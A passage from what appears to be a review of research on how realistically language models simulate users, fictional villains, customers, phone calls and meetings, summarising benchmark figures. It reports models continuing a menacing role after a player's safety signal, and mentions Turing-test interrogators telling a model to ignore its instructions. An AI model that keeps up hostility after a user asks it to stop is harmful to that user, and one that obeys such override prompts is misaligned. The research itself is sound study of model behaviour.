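| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The Claude models played only 200 of the conversations, so their figures are less certain. All the figures leave out users who didn't reply.

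Four of the five models pushed back more than people did, but GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed with its character. Its pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, Luna pushed back 21% of the time when another model judged the assistant correct and 49% when it judged the assistant wrong, compared with 19% and 24% for real users.

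In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the object cross. The real user then repeated the argument. Luna, playing that user, instead explained why the user's own argument was mistaken. Real people who hold a mistaken belief don't usually correct someone for agreeing with them.

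The exact percentages are open to doubt because a model from the same family as Luna judged both the pushback and the correctness. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged correctness instead, Luna still disputed wrong challenges about twice as often as correct ones. Real users showed a similar but smaller pattern.

Pushback is also different from bluntness or hostility. Good assistants correct factual errors, so a simulated user who argues a lot may still be showing the assistant's habits. People's reactions depend much less than Luna's on who is right. Someone practising an argument with a partner like Luna would meet about the usual resistance to a sound point, but roughly twice as much as usual to a mistaken one.

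### Playing villains

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models portray malice, using 800 portrayals of characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. The levels are moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean; flawed-but-good characters, who mean well but may use questionable methods; egoists, who put their own interests first; and villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon, who seek to harm others. Each model received a description of the character and the scene, and an instruction to behave as an expert actor.

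A language model then looked for moments that didn't fit the character and gave each a penalty from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the penalties, $D_m$ is the largest one, and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances to make a mistake in a longer conversation.

Paragons averaged 3.21, flawed-but-good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. Most of the drop came between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, and villains scored only slightly lower than egoists. The gap between paragons and villains is 0.59 points, about what four extra turns of speech would add, so it would be worth checking whether paragons simply spoke more.

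The most revealing example is a scene between two scheming monarchs, the manipulative queen Maeve and the paranoid king Erawan. Maeve wants to get into Erawan's tower, and in the original story she tries to seduce him. GLM-4.6, an open model from China, wrote a tense exchange of smiles and subtle provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 had Maeve call Erawan an "arrogant fool" and Erawan threaten to send her back in pieces. The judge also penalised Claude for having Maeve give away valuable information.

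Maeve's penalties show how the scoring works. GLM-4.6 received one penalty of 4 for her, and Claude received penalties of 5 and 3. If she spoke four times in each version, GLM-4.6 would score $5-2-0.4+0.6=3.2$ and Claude would score $5-4-0.5+0.6=1.1$.

Claude could write insults and threats here, but it failed to write a character who conceals what she wants. Yi and colleagues report that models often replaced scheming with this kind of open aggression. Among villains' negative traits, hypocrisy (3.55), deceitfulness (3.54) and selfishness (3.52) had the highest average penalties, and cruelty had a lower one (3.33).

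The differences between traits are small, though, and some don't fit the pattern. Loyal villains had an average penalty of 3.74 and even loyal paragons had 3.43, both higher than cruel villains. Results for individual characters are also mixed. Models did well with Francis Begbie, the violent and irritable bully in *Trainspotting*, and badly with Kate, the cold manipulator in *East of Eden*. But the highest penalty was for John Beecham from *The Alienist*, who is violent and paranoid. The evidence therefore only suggests that deceit is harder to play than aggression, and the clearest support comes from examples like Maeve.

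### Is safety training to blame?

Yi and colleagues argue that safety training causes the problem by teaching models to avoid the dishonesty and selfishness these roles need. They point out that Claude models, known for strong safety training, ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 systems at playing villains, though they ranked at or near the top of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which is based on people's votes between anonymous replies.

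Other results in the same study weaken this argument. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 played villains worst, scoring below every Claude model. Scores for Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 also dropped the most between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. The models differ in training data, size and much else, so a ranking can't isolate the effect of safety training.

Weak prompting could also explain the gap between heroes and villains. Villains scored 2.61 when Yi and colleagues addressed the model as the character and 2.60 when they addressed it as an actor. Letting models reason before answering didn't help either. But these are modest changes, and the models had no sample dialogue to imitate. A stronger test would give each model several pages of Maeve's lines from the book and see whether the gap closed.

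Scarce training data is a less convincing explanation. Villains make up only 2.6% of portrayals in the collection from which Yi and colleagues drew their characters. But egoists make up 27.5%, more than paragons, at 23.6%, and the models played egoists almost as badly as villains. If that collection is at all typical of fiction, the models had plenty of selfish characters to learn from.

Schemers may also simply be hard to write, since the writer has to keep track of what Maeve wants, what she pretends to want and what Erawan suspects. Researchers could test this with characters who deceive for good reasons, such as a friend hiding a surprise party or a spy working against a tyrant. If models played them as badly as Maeve, the problem would be deception itself, either because it takes skill or because training discourages it. If models played them well, the problem would more likely be malice.

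The most direct test is to train a model further on good values and see whether it gets worse at playing bad characters. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) did this with five small open models. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer some answers to others reduced the harmfulness of its answers in harmful roles from 0.574 to 0.176, but also reduced its faithfulness to the role from 0.789 to 0.561. The same method made the other four models less faithful too, and a second training method lowered faithfulness in four of the five.

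So values training can make a model worse at playing villains. But these models had already been through their developers' post-training, and they still played harmful roles with faithfulness scores between 0.64 and 0.84. The extra training also specifically targeted harmful roles, so the result doesn't show how much ordinary safety training contributes to the problem.

Safety training is even less likely to explain the customers' politeness, because no safety rule forbids writing "Wrong reservation". Training models to be helpful is a more plausible explanation. In a preliminary experiment, Mehri and colleagues found that a small Qwen base model behaved more like real users asking for writing help than its post-trained version did. This is consistent with Binz and colleagues' broader results on post-training.

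Evidence also comes from a model's internal activity. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations from the user's and the assistant's points of view. They subtracted the average internal activity for the assistant from the average for the user to get a direction representing the user's role. This direction pointed away from traits such as being accommodating and cooperative. When they pushed the model's activity in that direction, its requests became shorter and more casual.

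The push also made the model predict more often that a user would give up on a conversation, raising the rate from 48% to 67%. But the model identified the exact point at which the real user had left in no more than 6% of cases, however strong the push was. The push could make the model impatient in general, but it still couldn't predict what would exhaust a particular person's patience. The researchers didn't run the same analysis on the base model, so the experiment locates the bias but doesn't prove that post-training caused it.

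A model playing a hostile character can fail by dropping the role or by continuing when the user needs it to ease off. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as a menacing game character who was supposed to stay in role but respond when the player signalled a need to ease off. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of conversations. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B mostly had the opposite problem, continuing after the player's safety signal in 58% and 62% of conversations respectively. Ghate and colleagues suggest that each model reverted to the default behaviour it had learned in training. The players were simulated and chosen to cause trouble, so failures would presumably be less common in ordinary games.

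### Why don't more capable models do better?

Across the 18 systems in Yi and colleagues' ranking, villain scores were almost uncorrelated with Arena scores (about 0.04). GLM-4.6 ranked first as a villain and tenth in the Arena. But all of these systems were strong and their Arena scores covered a narrow range, so this doesn't show that a very weak model would play Maeve just as well.

Zhou and colleagues also found that, outside the GPT family, models with better general performance didn't reliably simulate customers more realistically. In Mehri and colleagues' study, larger models were consistently closer to real users in only two model families, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was closer than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

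This is likely because leaderboards and most benchmarks reward the opposite of what these roles require. Arena voters choose the reply they prefer to receive, and few people would prefer a curt reply like "No. Working." A more capable model may understand an impatient person better and still have a stronger tendency to be pleasant. Capability should help more when a role depends on planning, as Maeve's does, but only if the model uses it to pursue her goals.

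### What kindness does to tests and training

Kind simulated customers make an agent look better than it is. Customers who provide every detail at once and help the agent recover from its mistakes make its job easier. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Easy simulated users also made the assistant in Naous and colleagues' study look better than it was.

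Some of that gap may have other causes. The benchmark checks whether the agent left the database in exactly the expected state, so a person who strays slightly from the script can cause a "failure" that nobody minds. People considered 71% of the officially failed conversations successful, and a third of the officially successful ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. The simulators built specially to imitate people produced success rates below 63.6%, but Zhou and colleagues say this is because they had difficulty following complex instructions.

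Models also give overly generous ratings when they fill in the customer survey afterwards. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the people who had taken part in them. Its ratings of whether the agent seemed human ("no", "partially" or "yes") averaged 1.11 points higher than theirs, more than half the width of the scale. It also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for whether the task had been completed. GPT-5.1 had only read the conversations, which may explain some of its generosity.

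*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulators with real purchase outcomes and found that they failed to show which customers became less willing to buy. Lowering every simulated customer's politeness by the same amount wouldn't fix this. A shop that tested its sales agent on such customers could learn how to please people who were going to buy anyway, but not why the others left.

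The problem also affects assistants trained with simulated users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare them on writing tasks. People preferred the assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model to the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with a simulator built from real users' messages 58% of the time.

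Giving the role-playing model a variety of personas, including impatient ones, improved the resulting assistant. In an automated test, it met 57.7% of the requirements, compared with 53.6% without the personas and 61.5% with the simulator built from real messages. Real users differ from role-played ones in many ways besides being less kind, so kindness can't explain the whole gap.

### Rehearsing a difficult conversation

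Suppose Maya wants to tell Tom that she is tired of him cancelling plans, and she practises with a model playing him. After her opening line, the simulated Tom apologises, thanks her for her honesty and promises to do better, so she has practised only the easiest part of the conversation. The real Tom may say that she cancels too, make a joke of it, or just answer "ok", and the rehearsal has given her no practice at keeping her temper or deciding whether to press on.

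Some users of training tools notice that the simulated characters are too accommodating. Participants in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) found the coach too "agreeable" and asked for "stricter pushbacks". In *MedEasy* (2026), medical trainees described a simulated patient as clearer and more cooperative than many real ones, and one called it "a very ideal patient". *Beyond Compliance* (2026) criticizes simulated therapy clients for complying so readily that trainee counsellors get little practice with clients who avoid talking about what troubles them.

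There is much less evidence about whether this harms people's performance afterwards. *FaciliTrain* (2026) let people practise leading a simulated group discussion, and eight of the twelve participants said that the speakers all sounded alike and had little conflict (the next section returns to disagreement in groups). The participants' skills didn't measurably improve. But the sample was small and everyone practised with the same simulation, so the study can't show whether a less pleasant one would have taught them more. An easy partner may be useful at first for someone too anxious to begin.

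Simply telling the model to be difficult creates another problem. *PatientAct* (2026) points out that a simulated client told to be "resistant" will resist whether the therapist is empathic or dismissive. Maya could get the same sulky answer whether she made her point tactfully or cruelly, which would teach her that tact makes no difference. A model that stays hostile after she asks it to stop, as two of the models playing the menacing game character often did, could also upset her for no benefit.

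A designer could test for this by delivering Maya's complaint to the same simulated Tom several times, sometimes gently and sometimes as an attack. A believable Tom would be defensive more often after an attack, but would sometimes be defensive even when the complaint was gentle.

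## Do simulated conversations unfold like human ones?

A conversation can be unrealistic even if every message in it is believable. A model could write fifty messages in which Maya and Tom agree about everything, never misread each other and finish by setting a date for dinner. Few real friends would have a whole conversation like this. Researchers have looked for such problems by comparing whole transcripts written by models with those of human conversations.

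### Phone calls between strangers

In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025) had models write sets of 200 telephone calls, each matched to a real call's topic and to the callers' gender, age and education. The real calls came from the Switchboard corpus, which contains about 2,500 calls between strangers whom researchers had paired up and given a topic.

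Mayor and colleagues wrote a basic prompt that imitated the instructions to the original callers. They told the model to play a person on the phone with a stranger and make the call last 50 turns, where a turn is everything one person says before the other speaks. GPT-4's first calls had very bare openings and closings, so they added instructions for later sets. One was to exchange greetings and small talk at the start and finish politely. Another was to use "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh" to sound natural, and a third was to vary the format of its turns.

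GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each call one turn at a time, given the call so far. Vicuna, a small open model trained on chat conversations, and Wayfarer, a larger open model trained on role-play, couldn't follow that procedure, so they wrote each call all at once.

| Calls by | Words per turn | Alignment in meaning, earlier → later | Alignment in grammar, earlier → later |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.0 | 0.57 → 0.55 | 0.16 → 0.14 |
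| GPT-4, basic prompt | 52.7 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.28 → 0.33 |
| GPT-4, told to use "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh" | 56.4 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to vary its turns | 83.6 | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to use "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh" | 78.3 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.34 → 0.37 |
| Vicuna | 16.7 | 0.57 → 0.55 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| Wayfarer | 19.1 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.18 → 0.17 |

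The turn lengths are for the main part of the call. Claude's turns resemble written paragraphs. An 84-word turn takes about half a minute to say, and few people could plan one on the spot or would talk that long to a stranger without a response.

The other columns measure linguistic alignment, speakers' reuse of each other's words, sentence structures and ideas. If one caller says "We mostly cook at home" and the other replies "We mostly eat out", the second caller has copied the grammar and stayed on the same subject. Mayor and colleagues scored how similar each turn was to the next over the first ten pairs of turns on the topic, then compared the first five pairs with the last five.

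In the human calls, alignment fell slightly as the conversation went on. This agrees with some earlier findings, although psychologists have often described alignment as growing while speakers settle on shared ways of putting things. In the GPT-4 and Claude calls, alignment in meaning and grammar started much higher and rose. Word reuse was also more common in most of the model-written sets than in the human calls, but it clearly increased only in GPT-4's first set.

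Mayor and colleagues attribute much of this to an exaggerated preference for agreement. In GPT-4's first set, 24% of turns opened with "absolutely", and another 7.5% contained "I couldn't agree more". All the models also asked more questions than people did. If speakers agree, add a thought and ask a question in every turn, the turns will have similar grammar whatever the topic.

Length could also explain part of the gap in meaning, since two long paragraphs about food have more room to overlap than two short remarks. Vicuna and Wayfarer fit this explanation because they wrote short turns and had nearly human alignment. But they also wrote whole calls at once and had different training, so the study can't separate these causes. *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (Liu and Fourtassi, 2025) also found excessive alignment when GPT-4o and Llama 3 simulated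 talk between young children and their caregivers, and the simulated talk was less varied than real talk.

### "Oh", "okay" and "uh-huh"

In phone calls, "oh" usually shows that the speaker has just learned or realised something. "Uh-huh" signals the other person to carry on, and "okay" often marks the move from one part of a call to the next.

The human callers said "uh-huh" about once per 100 words, or roughly once every seven turns. Four of the six sets of model-written calls had almost none. The other two, written by GPT-4 and Claude with instructions to use it, had about one per 800 words. People usually say "uh-huh" and nothing else, so that the other person can continue, but the models often followed it with a full turn of their own.

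The models produced "oh" more easily, but no more naturally. In the set with this instruction, Claude's rate per 100 words was close to the human rate (0.68 against 0.57), but it began too many turns with the word. Mayor and colleagues report that 77% of the turns in that set began with "oh". Their rate per 100 words implies a lower share, nearer half, but a caller who reacted to every second remark as if it were news would still sound very odd. GPT-4 more clearly overused "oh", at twice the human rate.

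Except in Vicuna's calls, "okay" was rare, and the models tended to use it as an adjective, as in "that's perfectly okay". So telling a model to include a word can raise the word's frequency without teaching the model what people use it for.

### Hellos and goodbyes

The human callers took about 12 turns to reach the topic, and the models took between 4 and 10. Fewer than 30% of human openings included "how are you", but nearly all the model-written ones did. Callers said they were pleased to meet each other in 23% of human openings and in more than 80% of those written by models given extra instructions. "Okay" appeared in 94% of human openings and almost never in the models'.

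These human figures come from only 52 openings, because few of the recordings had a transcribed beginning. Mayor and colleagues found some of them by searching for words such as "hello", so the figures don't reliably measure how often people skip the greeting. A more telling difference is that a model tended to include a feature in every call or in none, while real callers varied.

Real openings also depend on the callers' circumstances. The Switchboard callers worked for the same company, and some discovered that they already knew each other, while others were curious about where their partner was calling from. A simulated call has no such circumstances unless a designer supplies them or the model makes them up. When the prompt lists the parts of a typical opening, the call includes them all, but the speakers have no reason to say any of them.

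At the end of a call, people usually say "okay" a few times to check that the other person is ready to stop (83% of human closings contained at least one). The models almost never did this, and they became effusive about how much they had enjoyed talking. They also took polite phrases literally. People can say "Talk to you again" without committing to another conversation, but the simulated strangers often went on to make an actual appointment.

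Only 136 of the 200 simulated calls in GPT-4's first set had a closing. The setup was partly responsible, because the prompt told the model not to finish early and Mayor and colleagues stopped generating at 50 turns.

### Users who won't leave

Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Real or Robotic?* that models have trouble ending conversations. They used WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between people and a chatbot. They gave a user simulator a person's first message and the chatbot's answer, and it had to write the person's next message or indicate that there wouldn't be one.

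The first experiment tested nine open models, each with 46 prompts, on 2,000 conversations. The real person left after the chatbot's first answer in 62% of these conversations, while the simulators continued between 87% and 99% of the time.

Ivey and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of predicted endings that were real) and recall $R$ (the share of real endings that the simulator predicted):

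$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The models scored between 0.02 and 0.21. Flipping a coin would score 0.55, with a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.5. Twelve of the researchers did the task and scored 0.60.

F1 exaggerates the gap because it rewards predicting endings often. A program that always predicted an ending would score about 0.77, higher than the researchers did. A better sign of a problem is that the simulators were about as likely to stop when the real person had stayed as when the person had left, whereas the researchers predicted an ending more often when there was one.

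To predict that someone will leave a conversation, a simulator has to infer what they wanted and whether the answer provided it. Even then it will often be wrong, because people also leave for outside reasons, such as a bus arriving. Still, missing 62% of departures is a large error, and it would make a chatbot tested on these simulators seem better at holding people's attention than it is.

When the person did reply, Ivey and colleagues compared the real and simulated messages on 21 measures of wording, grammar, meaning and style. Style included politeness, punctuation, capital letters and sentiment. They checked whether each measure correlated across conversations, for example whether the simulated messages were more polite in the conversations where the real ones were. The average correlations were low. For style, the best open models reached about 0.11, and GPT-5-mini, which they added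 later, reached 0.12.

The researchers' own guesses at the next message matched the real ones no better than the simulators' did on wording, meaning or style, and better only on grammar, so low scores alone don't show that the simulators are unlike people. After one message and one answer, a person might say too many different things for the next message to be predictable. Some simulated replies were still well outside the range of what a person might say. After a question about blood pressure statistics, one simulated user expressed "a sense of wonder at the intricacies of the human experience".

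In the largest experiment, with 100,000 conversations, simulators matched people most closely when the person's first message was long, polite and free of typos, as a model's would be. The match was worse when people wrote rudely or carelessly. The simulators also did better with people asking for stories than with people asking for code. Ivey and colleagues conclude that models have their own style and are better at simulating people who share it. An average score is therefore misleading for a designer whose users type like Tom.

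The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model, and simple prompts generally beat elaborate ones. Telling the simulator that it was a person talking to a chatbot helped. Mentioning that simulators could leave the conversation was the only part of the prompts that had much effect on whether they did, and even then the average F1 was only 0.11.

These results are also mixed on whether post-training makes models worse at simulating conversation. In three comparisons, base models were somewhat better than their post-trained versions at predicting endings, but no better at style and usually worse at wording and meaning. However, the test relied on instructions, which base models haven't been trained to follow. Naous and colleagues' UserLM-8b is a fairer guide to what a base model can do after further training.

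Ivey and colleagues released a first version of the study in September 2024, and its nine main models are from that year or earlier. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better overall and scored 0.15 and 0.20 on endings. Both are small or inexpensive models from 2025, so the result may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

### Can readers tell?

To test whether people notice differences in "uh-huh", Mayor and colleagues showed people transcripts and asked whether humans or bots had produced them. In one group, 741 people each read a four-turn snippet. In another, 340 people each read an excerpt of at least 400 words, with a pound for a correct answer.

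| | Judged human: four-turn snippets | Judged human: long excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Real calls | 44% | 64% |
| Model-written calls | 38% | 29% |

Readers who saw only four turns could barely tell simulated conversations from human ones, and the gap in the table could be due to chance. They were especially bad at judging openings, where they mistook real people for bots 71% of the time. They spotted the models much more easily in longer excerpts, probably because a habit such as starting every turn with "oh" becomes noticeable only after several turns.

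Vicuna and Wayfarer had come closest to people in turn length and alignment, yet readers judged their long excerpts human only 18% and 16% of the time. They judged those from Claude's first set human 48% of the time, even though its turns were six times too long. Each set supplied only about five long excerpts, so different excerpts could easily change this ranking. But it suggests that readers relied on something other than the features Mayor and colleagues had measured.

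### Why models can pass a Turing test and fail this one

Models have done much better in Turing tests, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and decides whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that interrogators judged GPT-4 with its best prompt to be human in 49.7% of games, and real people in 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a controlled version with five-minute conversations and found rates of 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people.

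Alan Turing's original test is harder for a machine to pass than a test with only one conversation partner, because the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to decide which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 such games. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time. In a 15-minute version with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, interrogators also chose GPT-5 at least 50% of the time.

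Those wins depended on a prompt that told the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When the prompt only told them to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of games and Llama 38%. GPT-4o, also without a character to play, won 21%, slightly less than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. Mayor and colleagues' prompts gave each caller an age and an education but no manner of speaking, so their results are more comparable to GPT-4.5's 36% without a character than to its 73% with one.

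The task was easier in other ways too. The games were typed, and a typical one contained eight messages, too few for most repetitive habits to show. A shy character can also say little without raising suspicion. The model wrote only one side of the conversation, while a human interrogator chose the subjects and kept the exchange moving. In the simulated phone calls, both speakers had the same habits and reinforced them in each other.

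The simulated phone calls should have been harder to detect than a model in a live Turing test, because people read transcripts and couldn't ask trick questions. The most accurate interrogators in live tests typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its instructions. In *displaced* Turing tests, people read interviews that someone else has conducted, and *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) reports that these readers took GPT-4 for human more often than they did real people. Readers' success at identifying the simulated calls from long excerpts is therefore a fairly bad sign for how realistic the calls were.

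A perfect copy of the human participants would win half the time, because interrogators could only guess. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is therefore not evidence of accurate simulation. It won more often because it differed from the human participants in ways that people associate with being human. Those differences may be useful to a designer who wants a believable stranger, but they are a problem for a researcher who wants to know how strangers talk.

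### Counting what goes wrong in a meeting

People in conversation misunderstand each other, dodge questions, repeat themselves and interrupt. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) argue that a good simulation should do these things about as often as people do. Their test, CoCoEval, counts ten such behaviours.

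One study uses 300 passages from transcripts of debates and of business, academic and government meetings. A model receives a description of the participants, a summary of the conversation so far and the previous 30 turns, then writes the next 30 turns for all the participants. The researchers compare these turns with what the participants actually said next.

No two groups would continue a meeting in the same way, so it would be unfair to expect a match in any one case. Kamoi and colleagues compare averages instead. If $f(r_i)$ is the number of times a behaviour occurs in continuation $i$, its average frequency over $N$ passages is

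$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(r_i)$$

With 300 passages, the quirks of individual meetings should largely cancel out. Like the rates for simulated customers, the average says nothing about timing.

The table shows averages for people, GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt, and a copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on human conversations. Both versions of GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time.

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with further training |
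|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting oneself | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Stating something false | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Misunderstanding someone | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Talking at length while adding little | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Repeating something needlessly | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Disagreeing despite consensus or evidence | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Interrupting | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Going off topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
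| Evading a question | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Being unclear about what one means | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1's speakers almost never misunderstood, interrupted or evaded anyone, but they wasted more words than people did. They were also more stubborn, but only in one set of formal debates, where they refused to give way 1.40 times per passage, compared with 0.34 for people. When the model wrote all 30 turns at once, nearly all ten behaviours disappeared. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 gave broadly similar results, although Claude wasted fewer words.

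One passage comes from a meeting about designing a remote control. In the human version, someone wrongly assumes that two features need the same chip, and a colleague says he isn't sure and it may be a different one. The manager returns to a problem from the start of the meeting, about using a voice function on a device that has to point at the television. They discuss whether infrared light bounces off walls, and then what happens if the customer has carpets on them. After 30 turns they have settled very little.

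Although the prompt told GPT-4.1 not to finish the conversation, its simulated team confirms the chip, assigns the drawings, sets deadlines for Friday and Monday, decides what the scroll wheel should do and schedules the next meeting.

A small extra test suggests that the problem isn't confined to meetings. In 25 long conversations between people and chatbots, real users persistently disagreed 0.92 times per passage and misunderstood something 0.48 times. GPT-4.1, playing the same users, persistently disagreed 0.20 times per passage and never misunderstood anything. The newer models in Huang's study pushed back more than people did, so the criticism that models disagree too little may already be out of date, but Huang didn't count misunderstandings.

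### How far to trust the counts

A model judge, o4-mini, did all of this counting. Kamoi and colleagues checked it against five people on 1,080 turns and found reasonable agreement on interruptions, evasion, repetition and unclear intent (correlations of 0.61 to 0.67). Agreement was weak on misunderstanding (0.21) and wordiness (0.19), and almost absent on self-contradiction (0.04). The people agreed little better with one another. On misunderstanding, their agreement was essentially zero, so there may be no firm human standard to measure the judge against.

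The judge's counts can also be wrong even when it agrees with people about which conversations have more of a behaviour. It flagged unclear intent in 42 turns, compared with about 10 for people, and evasion in 38, compared with about 17. These are the two most common human behaviours in the table, so people are probably clearer than the table suggests. The judge found only 12 interruptions, while people found 33. Other judges gave very different totals. GPT-5.1 found no misunderstandings and four to five times as much repetition as people did.

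The researchers also used o4-mini to remove many of the fillers, unnecessary repetitions and broken-off sentences from the business and academic transcripts before the comparison. The judge then found no interruptions in either set of recordings. The human figures for repetition and interruption in those meetings are therefore almost certainly too low.

GPT-4.1's zeros on evasion and unclear intent still count against it, since the judge tended to see both even where there was none. But these problems make the exact human frequencies an unreliable target. Those frequencies also come from professional settings, where a politician has reasons to dodge a question that Tom doesn't, so they may not apply to friends deciding where to eat. Even in professional settings, they varied widely. People evaded questions 2.56 times per passage in one set of government committees and 0.04 times in another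 set of government meetings.

### Asking for imperfection

As a possible remedy, Kamoi and colleagues told the models about the ten behaviours and asked them to use these as often as the speakers had in the conversation so far. The same judge also rated each continuation from 1 to 10 for consistency (how well its turns fitted with one another and with what came before) and collaborativeness (how much the speakers helped one another reach their goals).

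| | Consistency | Collaborativeness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.1, plain prompt | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4, plain prompt | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4.1, told about the behaviours | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1, told about the behaviours | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, told about the behaviours | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1, further training | 5.3 | 5.7 |

These scores are for writing one turn at a time. Plainly prompted models scored 8.2 to 9.8 for consistency across all the ways of generating turns.

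When GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were given the list, their conversations went from too orderly to chaotic. In one of GPT-5.1's continuations, colleagues keep suggesting that a professor wants to change a set of probabilities, and the professor keeps denying it. One such misunderstanding would be natural, but several in a row suggest that nobody is listening.

The likely reason is that a model writing one turn at a time is given the list thirty times. Each time, it can follow the instruction by adding a lapse, and it has no plan for the whole conversation to limit how often it does so. When GPT-4.1 wrote all 30 turns at once, the same instruction had little effect, and consistency stayed at 9.3. Writing five turns at a time gave a consistency score of 2.8, which is also well below the human score.

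Further training on 1,450 passages of human conversation produced the closest match to how people talk. The trained GPT-4.1 picked up some habits of particular settings, such as evading questions in committees. It also picked up people's small words of agreement, but overused them. In one exchange the speakers say, in turn, "Exactly", "Yeah, that makes sense", "That's right", "Alright" and "Okay". In the academic meetings it repeated something needlessly 9 times per passage, compared with 0.57 times for people. Penalising words the model had just used reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

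### The trouble with one score for a whole conversation

The trained model's scores in the second table, 5.3 and 5.7, are nearly the same as the human scores, but its mix of faults is different. Its speakers repeat themselves five times as often as people do and are unclear less than half as often. These differences offset each other when the faults are combined into a single score. GPT-5.1's scores of 4.6 and 4.5 are also close to the human ones, though its conversations contain many misunderstandings.

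This is a general weakness of rating whole conversations, and it comes from what the rating combines. A better judge wouldn't remove it, since o4-mini already agreed with people on these two ratings about as well as people agreed with one another. Researchers also usually treat a higher score as a better simulation, even though Claude Opus 4 scored higher than the people it was supposed to imitate.

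Ordinary readers probably favor the same thing. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, readers found scenes written by a single model with access to every character's information more natural than conversations between separate instances. Readers also mistook most real phone openings for the work of bots. Few people read transcripts of their own speech, so their idea of natural dialogue probably draws heavily on novels and films, where characters rarely say "uh-huh".

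A smooth transcript can therefore please every reader and still be a poor simulation, because it leaves out how people respond to problems in a conversation. When speakers never misunderstand each other or evade questions, they never have to correct a misunderstanding or decide whether to ask again. A manager who used GPT-4.1's design meeting to plan a real one would allow far too little time.

Messier conversations aren't always better, as the scores of 1.3 show, and smoothness does no harm in a scripted scene. Smoothness matters more when someone uses the transcripts as data. Some researchers have suggested using synthetic phone calls to improve software that divides real calls into their parts. People mark those divisions with "okay", but software trained on the calls GPT-4 and Claude wrote would have very few examples of it.

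## What happens when the speakers have different knowledge and goals?

People misunderstand each other partly because they can't see what the other person knows or wants. Suppose Maya has a hospital appointment that she hasn't told anyone about, and she messages her friend Tom to ask for a lift. If one model writes both characters, it can have Tom sense that something is wrong and cancel his plans to drive her, even though nothing in her message suggests a problem. A model that plays only Tom will probably tell her he's busy, as a real friend would if he didn't know about the appointment.

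### Private goals and secrets

Many tests of such situations build on *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a text-based role-playing environment with 40 characters and 90 scenarios. Each character has a job, a personality and a secret, and each scenario gives two characters separate goals. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. He privately aims to get $90, while the buyer privately aims to pay $80.

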